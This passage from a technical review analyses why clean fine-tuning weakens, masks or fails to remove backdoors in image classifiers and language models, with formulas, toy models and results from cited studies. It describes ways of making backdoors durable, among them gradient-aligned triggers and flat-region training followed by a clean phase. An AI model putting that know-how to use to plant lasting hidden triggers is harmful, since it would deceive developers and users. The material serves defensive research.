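A clean photograph doesn't contain the checkerboard trigger, but a gradient step on it changes weights that the backdoor also uses. The step can strengthen or weaken the backdoor, depending on its size and how the clean gradient aligns with the backdoor's gradient.

### The effect of one step

Let L_c be the loss on a batch of clean examples, and L_b the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's labels. A low L_b means a strong backdoor. Write g_c and g_b for the gradients of these losses at the current weights w. The defender computes only g_c and moves the weights to w − εg_c. For a small step, a loss changes by its gradient times the movement, so

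L_b(w − εg_c) ≈ L_b(w) − ε g_b·g_c

The inner product g_b·g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor, while a positive sum means clean training strengthens it. The sum is zero if the two losses depend on different weights, as with a dormant neuron's own weights, or if the network already fits the clean data so well that g_c is zero.

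The last layer of a classifier shows where the sign can come from. For one clean picture and one triggered picture, that layer's share of the inner product is

[Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)(p′ₖ − bₖ)] × (h·h′)

Here pₖ is the probability of class k on the clean picture, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and h is the picture's features. Primed symbols are the same quantities for the triggered picture, and bₖ is 1 for the attacker's class and 0 otherwise. Suppose only "cat" and "aeroplane" matter, and the network classifies clean pictures correctly with probability 0.9 and a triggered cat as "aeroplane" with probability 0.98. The sum in brackets is then −0.004 for a clean cat and +0.004 for a clean aeroplane. Training on clean cats therefore weakens the backdoor, while training on clean aeroplanes strengthens it, in proportion to how closely each picture's features resemble those of the triggered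 cat.

This may be why training only the last layer failed on the lightly poisoned networks that Min and colleagues tested, where triggered pictures had features like those of the target class.

The first-order formula leaves out the curvature of the backdoor loss, which matters most near a minimum, as in Wei and colleagues' analysis. For a single clean step, the curvature adds

(ε²/2) g_cᵀ H_b g_c

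H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of L_b. Near a minimum this term is positive or zero, so a large enough step tends to damage the backdoor whichever way it points. The first-order effects of different batches can cancel out, but the second-order effects add up. They also grow with the square of the learning rate, which may be one reason why high learning rates erase backdoors so well. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, fine-tuned a backdoored traffic-sign classifier on the same clean data at two learning rates. The ASR of the BadNets attack fell from almost 100% to 93.3% at a rate of 0.005, and to 3.1% at 0.01. Clean accuracy was about 97% in both cases.

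### A network with three weights

A tiny network makes the mechanism easy to follow:

f = a(ux + vt)

The input x is the ordinary content, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight v responds only to the trigger, but its signal is multiplied by a, which the normal task also uses. If a = 2, u = 1 and v = 3, the trigger adds a × v = 6 to the output.

The defender trains on one clean example with x = 1, t = 0 and label y, using the loss ½(f − y)². The gradients are eu for a, ea for u and zero for v, where e = au − y is the error. Training on this example therefore never changes v, whatever the label is.

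Suppose y = 1. The network outputs 2, so the error e starts at 1 and both a and u start to fall. If the steps are infinitely small (gradient flow), a changes at the rate −eu and u at the rate −ea. The quantity a² − u² then changes at the rate −2eau + 2eau = 0, so it stays at 3. Training ends when au = 1, which gives a² − 1/a² = 3 and a ≈ 1.82. The trigger's effect has dropped from 6 to 5.45, although the data contained no trigger and the trigger's own weight is still 3.

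If the backdoor loss is −av, the negative of the trigger's effect, its gradient with respect to the weights (a, u, v) is (−3, 0, −2). With y = 1, the clean gradient is (1, 2, 0), so the inner product of the two gradients is −3.

| Clean label y | Inner product at the start | Final a | Final effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1.82 | 5.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | +3 | 2.20 | 6.61 |

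With y = 2, the network already fits the example, so clean training changes nothing. With y = 3, the normal task requires a larger a, so clean training strengthens the backdoor.

Gradient flow can't erase this backdoor. Since a² − u² stays at 3, a never falls below √3, and the trigger's effect never falls below about 5.2. Larger steps weaken the backdoor more, because a step of size ε multiplies a² − u² by 1 − ε²e². With the same example and label (y = 1) but ε = 0.5, a settles at about 1.46 and the trigger's effect at about 4.4.

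### Gradients measured in language models

Before clean training began, Zhan and colleagues measured the inner product in their backdoored coding agents and divided it by the length of g_b. The result, which they called gradient compatibility, is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. It was negative at every model size: −0.121 for 3 billion parameters, −0.079 for 7 billion and −0.135 for 30 billion. This fits the formula, since clean training weakened all three backdoors. The 7-billion model had the least negative value and its backdoor survived best, but that backdoor had also been the strongest at the start.

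An experiment on variants of one backdoored model separated strength from compatibility, though only approximately, because both depend on the same weights. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the attack success rate after clean training ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, the rate generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

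Positive compatibility did not guarantee that a backdoor survived. In models altered to raise both quantities, compatibility was +0.001, +0.016 and +0.024, from smallest to largest, and the ASRs after clean training were 21%, 74% and 37%. One variant had a compatibility of +0.006 but a weak backdoor, and its ASR ended at 5%. The formula describes a single step from the starting weights, but the clean training took 3,000 steps, and both gradients can change direction along the way. Zhan and colleagues also measured the altered models' compatibility on the attacker's clean data, which came from different tasks than the developer's.

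Cui and colleagues compared two triggers for a sentiment backdoor. For each trigger, they measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths and lies between −1 and 1. An ordinary trigger of rare tokens had a similarity of 0.20, and fine-tuning on clean SST-2 sentences cut its ASR from 100% to 70%. A trigger chosen to align the gradients had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

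Cui and colleagues conclude that misaligned gradients suppress a backdoor and aligned ones preserve it. The difference is in the expected direction, but 0.20 is positive, and the first-order formula predicts that a positive inner product strengthens the backdoor. The mismatch may arise because they measured gradients with respect to the final layer's output vectors, whereas the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights. Two inputs can have similar gradients for those vectors and quite different gradients for the weights. Two triggers are also too few to establish how similarity and durability are related.

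Cui and colleagues then trained the backdoored models for another round on programming and mathematics problems. They mixed in clean SST-2 sentences to preserve the models' skill at judging sentiment, a practice known as data replay. They compared the two triggers with one chosen to make the backdoor easy to learn, and with a backdoor inserted by editing weights directly. Each cell gives the ASR at release, after the clean SST-2 round, and after the final round.

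| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 100%, 70%, under 30% | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| Easily learned trigger | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| Edited weights | 69%, 48%, 51% | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| Trigger with aligned gradients | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Clean training on the same task nearly or completely removed the ordinary backdoor from two of the three models, but left it with a 70% attack success rate (ASR) in the smallest. Clean training also weakened the backdoor with the easily learned trigger, even though that backdoor, too, had a 100% ASR in all three models at release.

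The edited-weight backdoor looks durable, but its figures may be weak evidence of that because the study reports no baseline. SST-2 has two labels in roughly equal numbers, so a model with no backdoor would score about 50% if the attacker's output was one of those labels and the test included sentences for which that label was correct.

In the 1.5-billion model, Cui and colleagues also varied how the final round protected earlier skills, but only for the trigger with aligned gradients.

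| Final round | ASR | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no SST-2 data | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with clean SST-2 data | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Without SST-2 sentences, the model lost some of its skill at judging sentiment and about a third of its backdoor. Adding clean sentences preserved both. A positive inner product would produce this result, because each clean step that maintains the normal task also maintains the backdoor. Freezing has a simpler explanation, since training can't erase what is stored in frozen weights, and the poor programming score suggests that the model learned little in that round. Reversing the order of the two rounds changed almost nothing, with ASRs of 99% and 98%.

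### Forgetting on purpose

When a network already fits the clean data well, g_c is small and fine-tuning barely moves the weights. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, get around this by making the clean loss large on purpose. Their method, SEAM, has two stages:

1. Give a small set of clean pictures randomly chosen wrong labels, new ones in each epoch, and train until the network's accuracy on those pictures collapses. For ten classes, the threshold is 20%.
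2. Train on other clean pictures with correct labels until accuracy is back to 97% of its original value.

To analyse the first stage, they treat the network as linear in its weights near the current ones. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output on input x with respect to the weights. After training on pictures X_F, the output on any inputs X changes by

φ(X) φ(X_F)ᵀ [φ(X_F) φ(X_F)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ r

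where r is the residual, the gap between the labels and the network's current predictions, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. The product φ(X)φ(X_F)ᵀ measures how far the two sets of inputs depend on the same weights, much as the inner product did for a single step. If the residual is zero, no output changes, with or without a trigger. Zhu, Tang and colleagues prove that, in this approximation, random wrong labels make the residual as large as possible for a given set of pictures, so they disturb an unknown backdoor as much as those pictures can.

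They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99%. They took 1,000 clean pictures, gave between 100 and 1,000 of them wrong labels, and trained the classifier on the full set for one epoch, only about four steps at their batch size of 256. Clean accuracy and the ASR both fell further as the number of wrong labels increased, until both were almost zero. The ASR fell slightly faster.

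It is less clear why the second stage restores the normal task but not the backdoor. Zhu, Tang and colleagues argue that the correctly labelled pictures overlap strongly with other clean pictures and only weakly with triggered ones. But the linear approximation can't fully explain the result, because if φ stays fixed and both stages use the same pictures, training to convergence leads to the same weights with or without first training on wrong labels. SEAM uses different pictures in the two stages, which accounts for some of the difference, but changes in the network's features probably also matter.

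Step size may also contribute, as the three-weight network shows. Suppose the correct label is 2, which the network already gives, so ordinary fine-tuning changes nothing. Suppose we then train it to output 0 and afterward to output 2 again. With infinitely small steps, a returns exactly to 2 and the trigger's effect returns to 6. With ε = 0.3, the clean output still returns to 2, but the trigger's effect ends at about 4.9. Large steps shrink a² − u² in both stages, and training on clean data does not restore it.

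Zhu, Tang and colleagues score a repair by its fidelity, which is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, both measured after the repair, divided by clean accuracy before it. With clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, SEAM reached a fidelity of about 90% in under a minute. Rival methods, including fine-pruning and attention distillation, took around an hour to reach 50% to just over 70%.

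### Do backdoored networks sit in sharp minima?

A minimum of the loss is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move away from it. The usual measure is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Researchers have proposed that sharp minima explain why fine-tuning removes backdoors, but some mean the clean loss and others the backdoor loss, and a backdoored network could be sharp in one and flat in the other.

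In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) propose that a backdoored network ends in a sharper minimum of the loss on clean data because it has to fit two kinds of data, and that moving it to a smoother minimum removes the backdoor. They measured sharpness by λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, which was about 20 for CIFAR-10 classifiers without a backdoor and between 564 and 716 for those with one. They then fine-tuned for 100 epochs on clean data equal to 1% of the training set.

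| Weights trained | BadNets: λ_max | BadNets: ASR | BadNets: clean accuracy | Blended: λ_max | Blended: ASR | Blended: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 574 | 100% | 93.0% | 716 | 100% | 94.1% |
| All, ordinary steps | 4.4 | 4.9% | 85.9% | 4.7 | 4.8% | 87.6% |
| Last layer, ordinary steps | 556 | 98.3% | 90.2% | 542 | 97.3% | 93.5% |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 | 0.4% | 91.2% |

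Low curvature and a low ASR occur together in every row, but that does not show that one causes the other. The two successful repairs also reduced clean accuracy the most, so they may have disturbed the network more. They left λ_max far below 20, its value in a network that never had a backdoor, which is more smoothing than undoing the backdoor should require.

The natural-gradient method suggests another explanation. It replaces the ordinary step with

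w ← w − εF⁻¹g_c

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the network's predictions on clean data change when the weights move. Multiplying by F⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions that hardly affect clean predictions. A backdoor leaves clean predictions alone almost by definition, so it may depend on just those directions. The method could then remove the backdoor by moving further where ordinary steps barely move, with the lower curvature as a side effect.

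Running ordinary gradient steps on the last layer for much longer could weaken the backdoor further, but only for some triggers. After 2,500 epochs, the attack success rate was 7.1% for Blended and 0.3% for SIG, but 82.3% for BadNets and 86.2% for Trojan.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a later paper from the same group (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues), offers a theoretical argument for the sharper minimum. Its theorem gives backdoored networks a higher upper limit on curvature, which does not prove that their curvature is higher. The paper also tests a smoothing method on English-to-German machine translation. The method cut the BLEU score for the attacker's translations from 99.2 to 3.0, while the score for ordinary translations fell only from 27.0 to 26.6. The comparison does not include plain fine-tuning, so it does not show that smoothing caused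 the drop.

Pham and colleagues tested networks along a straight line from the weights of a backdoored classifier to those of its fine-tuned version. The clean loss hardly changed along the line, with no barrier between the two networks, while the backdoor loss climbed steadily and the ASR fell to nearly zero. This does not look much like an escape from a sharp minimum, although λ_max describes only the steepest direction and other directions can be flat. It fits better with the view that moving the weights raises the backdoor loss rather than the clean loss.

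If the curvature of the backdoor loss decides how long a backdoor lasts, backdoors planted in flat regions should survive fine-tuning, and Wei and colleagues' backdoors did to some extent. Pham and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without sharpness-aware minimisation. In some attacks, they also added a second phase of training on clean data at a low learning rate before the network was released. This phase penalised changes to weights that the first phase relied on. The table gives the ASR after each repair.

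| How the attacker trained the network | Fine-tuning at 0.005 | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | Attention distillation | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Flat region | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Ordinary training, then clean phase | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Flat region, then clean phase | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Flatness alone defeated FT-SAM, the repair that itself uses sharpness-aware minimisation, but hardly protected the backdoor from plain fine-tuning. The clean phase gave much more protection against the other repairs, even though it is itself a form of clean fine-tuning. The learning rate seems to explain why. When Pham and colleagues ran the clean phase without the penalty on a network from a flat region, the ASR stayed at 100% for rates up to 0.005 and fell to 7% at 0.01. Clean training at a low learning rate can improve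 the network's fit to clean data without removing the backdoor, which leaves less for later fine-tuning to correct. In line with this, clean gradients early in the defender's fine-tuning were much smaller for networks trained in two phases than for ordinary ones.

Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed, but a backdoor evidently doesn't have to be sharp. *BadCLIP++* (2026) studies models that match pictures with captions. It reports a λ_max for the backdoor loss of about 160,000 with its own attack and 327,000 with an earlier one, and argues that the lower curvature helps the backdoor survive clean fine-tuning. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that poisoning a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits only slightly raised the curvature with respect to the weights. It also cites work by Hong and colleagues, who edited weights by hand to make backdoors with eigenvalues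 up to 100 times smaller.

There is very little evidence on this for language models. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) held the weights fixed and measured the loss as a function of the trigger's features in the text encoders of vision-language models. It found smooth, symmetric basins in backdoored encoders and irregular ones in clean encoders. This is the opposite of what the sharp-minimum account might suggest, but because the weights were fixed, it does not show how the loss responds to fine-tuning. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) compares clean and backdoored four-layer language models to see whether sharpness can reveal faulty training when accuracy does not. That is a question about detection, and a model whose sharpness makes it easy to detect could still keep its backdoor through fine-tuning.

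### Weight decay as a rival explanation

Weight decay shrinks even the weights that get no gradient from clean data, so it could in principle erase a backdoor without any interaction between the clean and backdoor losses. For a weight with no other gradient, the fraction that remains after training is about

exp(−λ Σε / (1 − μ))

where λ is now the weight decay, Σε is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and μ is the momentum.

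This formula gives the figure of about 1% for Li and colleagues' fine-tuning of the aeroplane classifier. The learning rates add up to 80 × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …), or about 8.9. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies this by ten, and multiplying by the weight decay then gives 0.0089. In the three-weight network, v would fall from 3 to 2.97.

A signal that passes through many layers of unused weights shrinks at each one. Over 16 layers, with nothing to rescale it in between, it would shrink by about 13%. That is still small compared with a fall in the attack success rate from 100% to 17%. Halving a single weight would take about 78 times as much training at the same average rate.

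Weight decay has even less effect in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. They inserted the backdoors with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and set the decay to 0.01. If the clean training used the same value, its 3,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by only 0.15%.

Weight decay can matter much more with Adam, an older version of the optimiser, if the decay is added to the loss as a penalty. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so a weight whose only gradient comes from the penalty moves by roughly the full learning rate at every step, however weak the penalty is. At a learning rate of 0.0001, such a weight would go from 0.05 to zero in about 500 steps. This applies only to weights that get no gradient from the clean data, such as those in the embedding of a word that never appears in it.

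## What remains in the network after the backdoor stops working

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the trigger no longer changes the network's answer. The network may still associate the trigger with the attacker's label, but too weakly to affect the answer.

Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 4 points above "aeroplane" on a picture of a cat, and stamping the checkerboard on the picture adds 6 points to "aeroplane". The backdoor works because the classifier now answers "aeroplane". If fine-tuning shrinks the checkerboard's contribution to 3.5 points, the classifier answers "cat" again. If the same happens with other pictures, the ASR is zero, yet more than half of the association remains. Fine-tuning could also bring the ASR to zero by raising the 4-point lead to 7 and leaving the checkerboard's contribution at 6. The association would then be as strong as before, but masked by the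 normal task.

Researchers look for remaining traces of the backdoor by retraining the fine-tuned network on a few poisoned examples, mixing its weights with those of the backdoored network, or comparing its neurons' activity with that of other networks.

### How fast the backdoor comes back

Suppose each epoch of poisoned training adds one point to the checkerboard's contribution. The weakened backdoor in the example then works again after one epoch and the masked one after two, while a network that never had the backdoor needs five. Fast relearning therefore suggests that at least part of the backdoor remained, but it isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning weakened the association or masked it.

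Sha and colleagues ran this test on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a BadNets backdoor. Cleaning had cut its ASR from 95.4% to 7.3%. They then retrained it with the original trigger and training recipe, poisoning 10% of the images, and the ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs. A network that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. With 1% of the images poisoned, the never-backdoored network took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while networks repaired by various methods passed that level in three to six.

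The repair method also matters. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, the ASR after three epochs was 2.3% for a network repaired by super-fine-tuning and 76.3% for one treated with anti-backdoor learning, which isolates suspicious training examples and trains the network to unlearn them.

The repaired network might relearn the backdoor faster because the repair left its weights in a state from which it learns anything quickly, rather than because some of the backdoor remains. Giving the never-backdoored network the same repair would test this. A second control would be to teach both networks a new trigger. If the repaired network learns its old trigger much faster than the new one, while the never-backdoored network learns both at the same speed, the advantage is specific to the old association. Sha and colleagues describe neither control.

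Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), who also developed feature shift tuning, ran a more sensitive test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained repaired classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten contained the trigger. They kept the number of triggered images this low because ten BadNets images would have substantially raised the ASR even of a network that had never been backdoored. They also included a network repaired by "exact purification", which is fine-tuning on images that carry the real trigger and correct labels.

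The table gives the ASR before and after retraining, for CIFAR-10 networks with an original poison rate of 5%.

| Network | BadNets, 5 poisoned images | Blended, 1 image | SSBA, 10 images | Label-consistent, 2 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6%, 0.2% | 0.9%, 8.1% | 0.6%, 1.3% | 0.8%, 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9%, 1.1% | 3.4%, 4.9% | 0.5%, 2.5% | 0.5%, 0.4% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8%, 100% | 0.8%, 99.9% | 0.6%, 85.5% | 0.4%, 90.4% |
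| FT-SAM | 2.1%, 100% | 2.0%, 78.9% | 4.8%, 72.2% | 3.1%, 97.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2%, 100% | 0.3%, 54.9% | 0.4%, 82.7% | 0.9%, 97.9% |

Before retraining, the network repaired by feature shift tuning and the never-backdoored network had almost the same attack success rate (ASR). Retraining with a single poisoned image then restored the Blended backdoor almost completely in the repaired network, but raised the never-backdoored network's ASR only to 8.1%. This is strong evidence that part of the backdoor remained after the repair.

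The network that underwent exact purification had also learned the backdoor and then been fine-tuned, yet it relearned the backdoor slowly, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the fast relearning. But slow relearning doesn't prove that the association is gone. Training on correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger may teach a network to discount the trigger, which would leave the old association in place and add a new one that counteracts it.

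### Mixing the weights

Min and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lie on the straight line from the backdoored weights W₀ (t = 0) to the repaired weights (t = 1).

In the invented example, suppose the cat's lead stays at 4 points while the checkerboard's contribution falls linearly from 6 points in the backdoored network (t = 0) to 3.5 in the repaired one (t = 1). The backdoor then stops working at t = 0.8, when the contribution no longer exceeds the cat's lead. If the repair had removed the association completely, the contribution would have fallen to zero at t = 1, and the backdoor would have stopped working at t = 1/3.

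The real networks showed a similar contrast. The ASR rose above 20% when t was below 0.5 with ordinary repairs, but with exact purification it stayed low until t was below 0.2, when more than 80% of each weight came from the backdoored network. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too close to the backdoored weights, so a little training on poisoned data can restore the backdoor. Wei and colleagues extended the line from the backdoored weights past the fine-tuned ones and found that the ASR kept falling, which is consistent with this conclusion.

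This test measures how close a repaired network is to a working backdoor along only one line. A mixture includes backdoored weights, so its ASR doesn't directly measure what the repaired network has kept.

If nearness is the problem, moving further away should help. Min and colleagues' own repair, path-aware minimisation, computes each gradient at weights shifted part of the way back towards the backdoored ones:

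W ← W − ε∇L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

Here ρ is the size of the shift. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted weights, so the gradient against it is larger and the network ends up further away. After the same relearning test, the ASR ranged from 2.7% to 8.3% across the four attacks. The method trains on reconstructed triggers as well as clean images, so this result does not apply to clean fine-tuning.

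### A definition of complete unlearning

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, define what a complete repair would achieve. They treat the network's history as three lessons: the normal task, the backdoor and the unlearning. If f_c is the network after the first lesson and f_u the network after the third, unlearning is complete when

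f_u(x) = f_c(x) for every clean input and every triggered input x.

A real network usually learns the normal task and the backdoor from the same poisoned data. Zhu and colleagues argue that one can analyze the two separately because their gradients tend to be nearly at right angles.

The definition requires more than a low ASR. A network that labels every stamped cat "frog" has an ASR of zero but fails the definition, because a clean network would label it "cat". But the definition covers only outputs, and two networks could give the same label to every photograph, stamped or not, yet relearn the backdoor at different speeds. A network that meets the definition could therefore still hold a masked association.

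To find out what unlearning requires, Zhu and colleagues treat the network as linear in its weights. Write W_c, W_b and W_u for the weights after the normal task, the backdoor and the unlearning. For a triggered input x, the unlearning must cancel the change that the backdoor lesson made:

∇f(x)·(W_u − W_b) = −∇f(x)·(W_b − W_c)

According to one analysis, unlearning should move the weights opposite to the direction that learning the backdoor moved them, and at right angles to the direction for the normal task. Clean fine-tuning may cancel part of the backdoor where the clean and backdoor gradients overlap, but nothing in the clean loss would make it cancel exactly the right amount, so on this account clean data alone would remove the backdoor completely only by coincidence.

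Zhu and colleagues' own repair, BI-BAU, constructs images that activate the backdoor and trains the network to classify them correctly. Extra terms in the loss steer the changes along the backdoor's direction. Across four attacks, training without these terms left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5.3%, which rose to 65.7% after relearning. With the terms, the average was 3.0% before relearning and 6.8% after. Because the two versions had similar ASRs before relearning, the initial ASR was a poor guide to how much of the backdoor remained.

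Across ten attacks, the attack success rate after relearning averaged 12.5% with the full method, compared with 45% to 78% with five other repairs. Path-aware minimisation was the best of those five, but its 45% is far above the rate Min and colleagues had found on their four attacks. BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%.

A reference network that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on real triggers with correct labels averaged 10.0% after relearning, but reached 70.8% on Refool, the attack that imitates reflections. Even this training may have left some of the backdoor in place, or any network may quickly learn to respond to reflections. Testing a never-backdoored network on Refool would help distinguish between these explanations.

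### Traces in the activations

Retraining changes the network under study, whereas a comparison of activations leaves it as it is. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compare a repaired network with the backdoored network it came from and with a clean one. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" takes three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons whose output the trigger changes most.
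2. Record the same neurons in all three networks on triggered images, and measure how similar each network's activity is to the backdoored network's.
3. Rescale the similarity so that the backdoored network scores 1 and the clean network scores 0, then average over the layers.

If S_R and S_C are the similarities of the repaired and clean networks to the backdoored one in a given layer, that layer's score is

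(S_R − S_C) / (1 − S_C)

For example, similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of about 0.67.

Many repaired networks had an ASR near zero but a high coefficient. Networks repaired with feature shift tuning had a low ASR and a notably high coefficient. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that the method's new last layer disconnects the output from features that still respond to the trigger. That is close to pure masking, and it would explain why Min and colleagues could bring those backdoors back so easily.

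A residue in the activations should also help an attacker who can alter the trigger but not the network. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that slightly altered triggers raised the average ASR over seven attacks from 4.4% to 96.0% after FT-SAM and from 2.4% to 96.5% after feature shift tuning. But much of this effect doesn't come from the old backdoors, because small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can fool almost any image classifier. On CIFAR-10, similar alterations succeeded 85% of the time on never-backdoored networks and 94% on repaired ones. The evidence that a residue helps is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates were 40% and 71%.

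Min and colleagues dealt with this problem by selecting image alterations that did not affect a network repaired by exact purification. These alterations raised the attack success rate of other repaired networks by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on networks that had never been backdoored. They also had little effect on images without the trigger, so the original trigger still contributed to the result.

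Activation scores and relearning tests can give conflicting results. Zhu and colleagues used a rescaled version of the coefficient on WaNet backdoors. BI-BAU scored 0.1764 and a rival method, SAU, scored 0.1765, but after relearning, the ASR was 12.8% for BI-BAU and 96.1% for SAU. A low score therefore doesn't rule out that part of the backdoor remains. The coefficient compares only the neurons that the trigger affected most in the original network, and a small change in their activity, or a remnant elsewhere, may be enough to make relearning fast.

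### A backdoor direction in language models

For language models, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found a more specific internal trace. In each layer, they averaged the model's activations over responses to triggered prompts (μ_t) and to ordinary prompts (μ_o). They took the difference δ = μ_t − μ_o and removed the part that lies along μ_o:

b = δ − [(μ_o·δ)/‖μ_o‖²] μ_o

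The vector b, scaled to length one, is the backdoor direction for that layer.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the backdoor depends on this direction by editing the weights so that layers 12 to 34 could no longer write along it. For a backdoor that made the model answer with an insult, this cut the ASR from 100% to 5.5% in Gemma-3-4B and to 2.5% in Qwen3-4B. A fuller version of the method, which also protects the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, cut the ASR from 100% to 0.5% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. When they translated the direction into words from the model's vocabulary, the direction for the insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the direction for a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code gave "KEY" and "SECRET".

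The study also includes clean fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples for five epochs. This left the insult backdoors with attack success rates of 0%, 0%, 3.5% and 22.5% across the two 4-billion-parameter models and two triggers. The rates for eight other backdoors, which made the models refuse harmless requests or insert the key, stayed between 92% and 100%.

The models whose insult backdoor stopped working are good candidates for testing whether any trace of it remains. If the trigger still pushed their activations as far along the old direction as before, later layers would have to be ignoring or counteracting that push, and the association would be masked. If the push were smaller, the association would have weakened. Kim and colleagues plot activations along the direction before and after their own edit, but no one appears to have published the same measurement after clean fine-tuning.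 Kim and colleagues also leave open whether a model can relearn a backdoor that their edit has removed.

Such a measurement would need to separate recognition of the trigger from the response it produces. For the insult backdoor, Kim and colleagues averaged over the words of the response, so the direction partly reflects the insult itself. A model that no longer writes insults would score lower even if it still recognised the trigger. For the refusal backdoor, they avoided this problem by pairing the same response with the triggered and untriggered prompts. The same method could help in looking for what remains of a backdoor.

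### What the residue means for decay

In image classifiers, the ASR can fall to the level of a network that never had a backdoor, even though the association between trigger and target label is still strong enough for a few poisoned images to raise the ASR again. This happens with FT-SAM and feature shift tuning, which use only clean data, so the low ASR in those experiments doesn't prove that clean training removed the association completely.

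The association may still have weakened a great deal. With the probabilities assumed earlier, a Bayesian who saw Min and colleagues' original poisoned data, about 2,250 images with false labels, would have about 10,300 nats of evidence for the backdoor. One more poisoned image adds 4.6 nats, and repeating it for five epochs adds nothing. That image could change the Bayesian's answer only if the odds on the backdoor were already at least 1 to 99. So a Bayesian who behaved like the repaired Blended network would have lost nearly all the evidence for the backdoor, but would still give it a probability of about 1% or more. But if fine-tuning only masked the association, as the activations suggest for feature shift tuning, the association may have weakened much less.

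## Which Bayesian assumptions fail in network training

An exact Bayesian learner would keep a backdoor that no clean example contradicts, but fine-tuning on clean data often weakens or erases it. At least five explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right. The network may lose the evidence from its earlier training. The clean data alone may justify a normal answer to inputs with the trigger. A backdoored network may fit clean data slightly worse. The clean data may contain things that resemble the trigger. The backdoor may also share weights with the normal task.

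### Lost memory

Suppose a network learns from the attacker's data A and then from the defender's clean data B. If θ stands for its weights, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ|A, B) = log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A) + constant

In a Bayesian update, the posterior from the attacker's data, p(θ|A), serves as the prior for the clean data B. Clean fine-tuning omits the log p(θ|A) term and only raises log p(B|θ), which is the same as lowering the clean loss. The attacker's data therefore affect the result only through the weights at which fine-tuning starts.

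Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, put an approximation of the missing term back. At the weights θ* learned from A, the old log posterior has a peak, so its slope is zero and a second-order expansion gives

log p(θ|A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ P (θ − θ*)

The matrix P describes how steeply the posterior falls in each direction. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep only the diagonal. They estimate it from the Fisher information Fᵢ, which measures how much the network's predictions change when weight i moves. Reversing the sign turns the log posterior into a loss:

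L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

This method is called elastic weight consolidation. The coefficient λ sets how much the old task counts, and it is zero in ordinary fine-tuning. If L_B and Fᵢ are averages per example, Bayes' rule implies that λ is the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones, which is 20 for 50,000 old photographs and 2,500 new ones.

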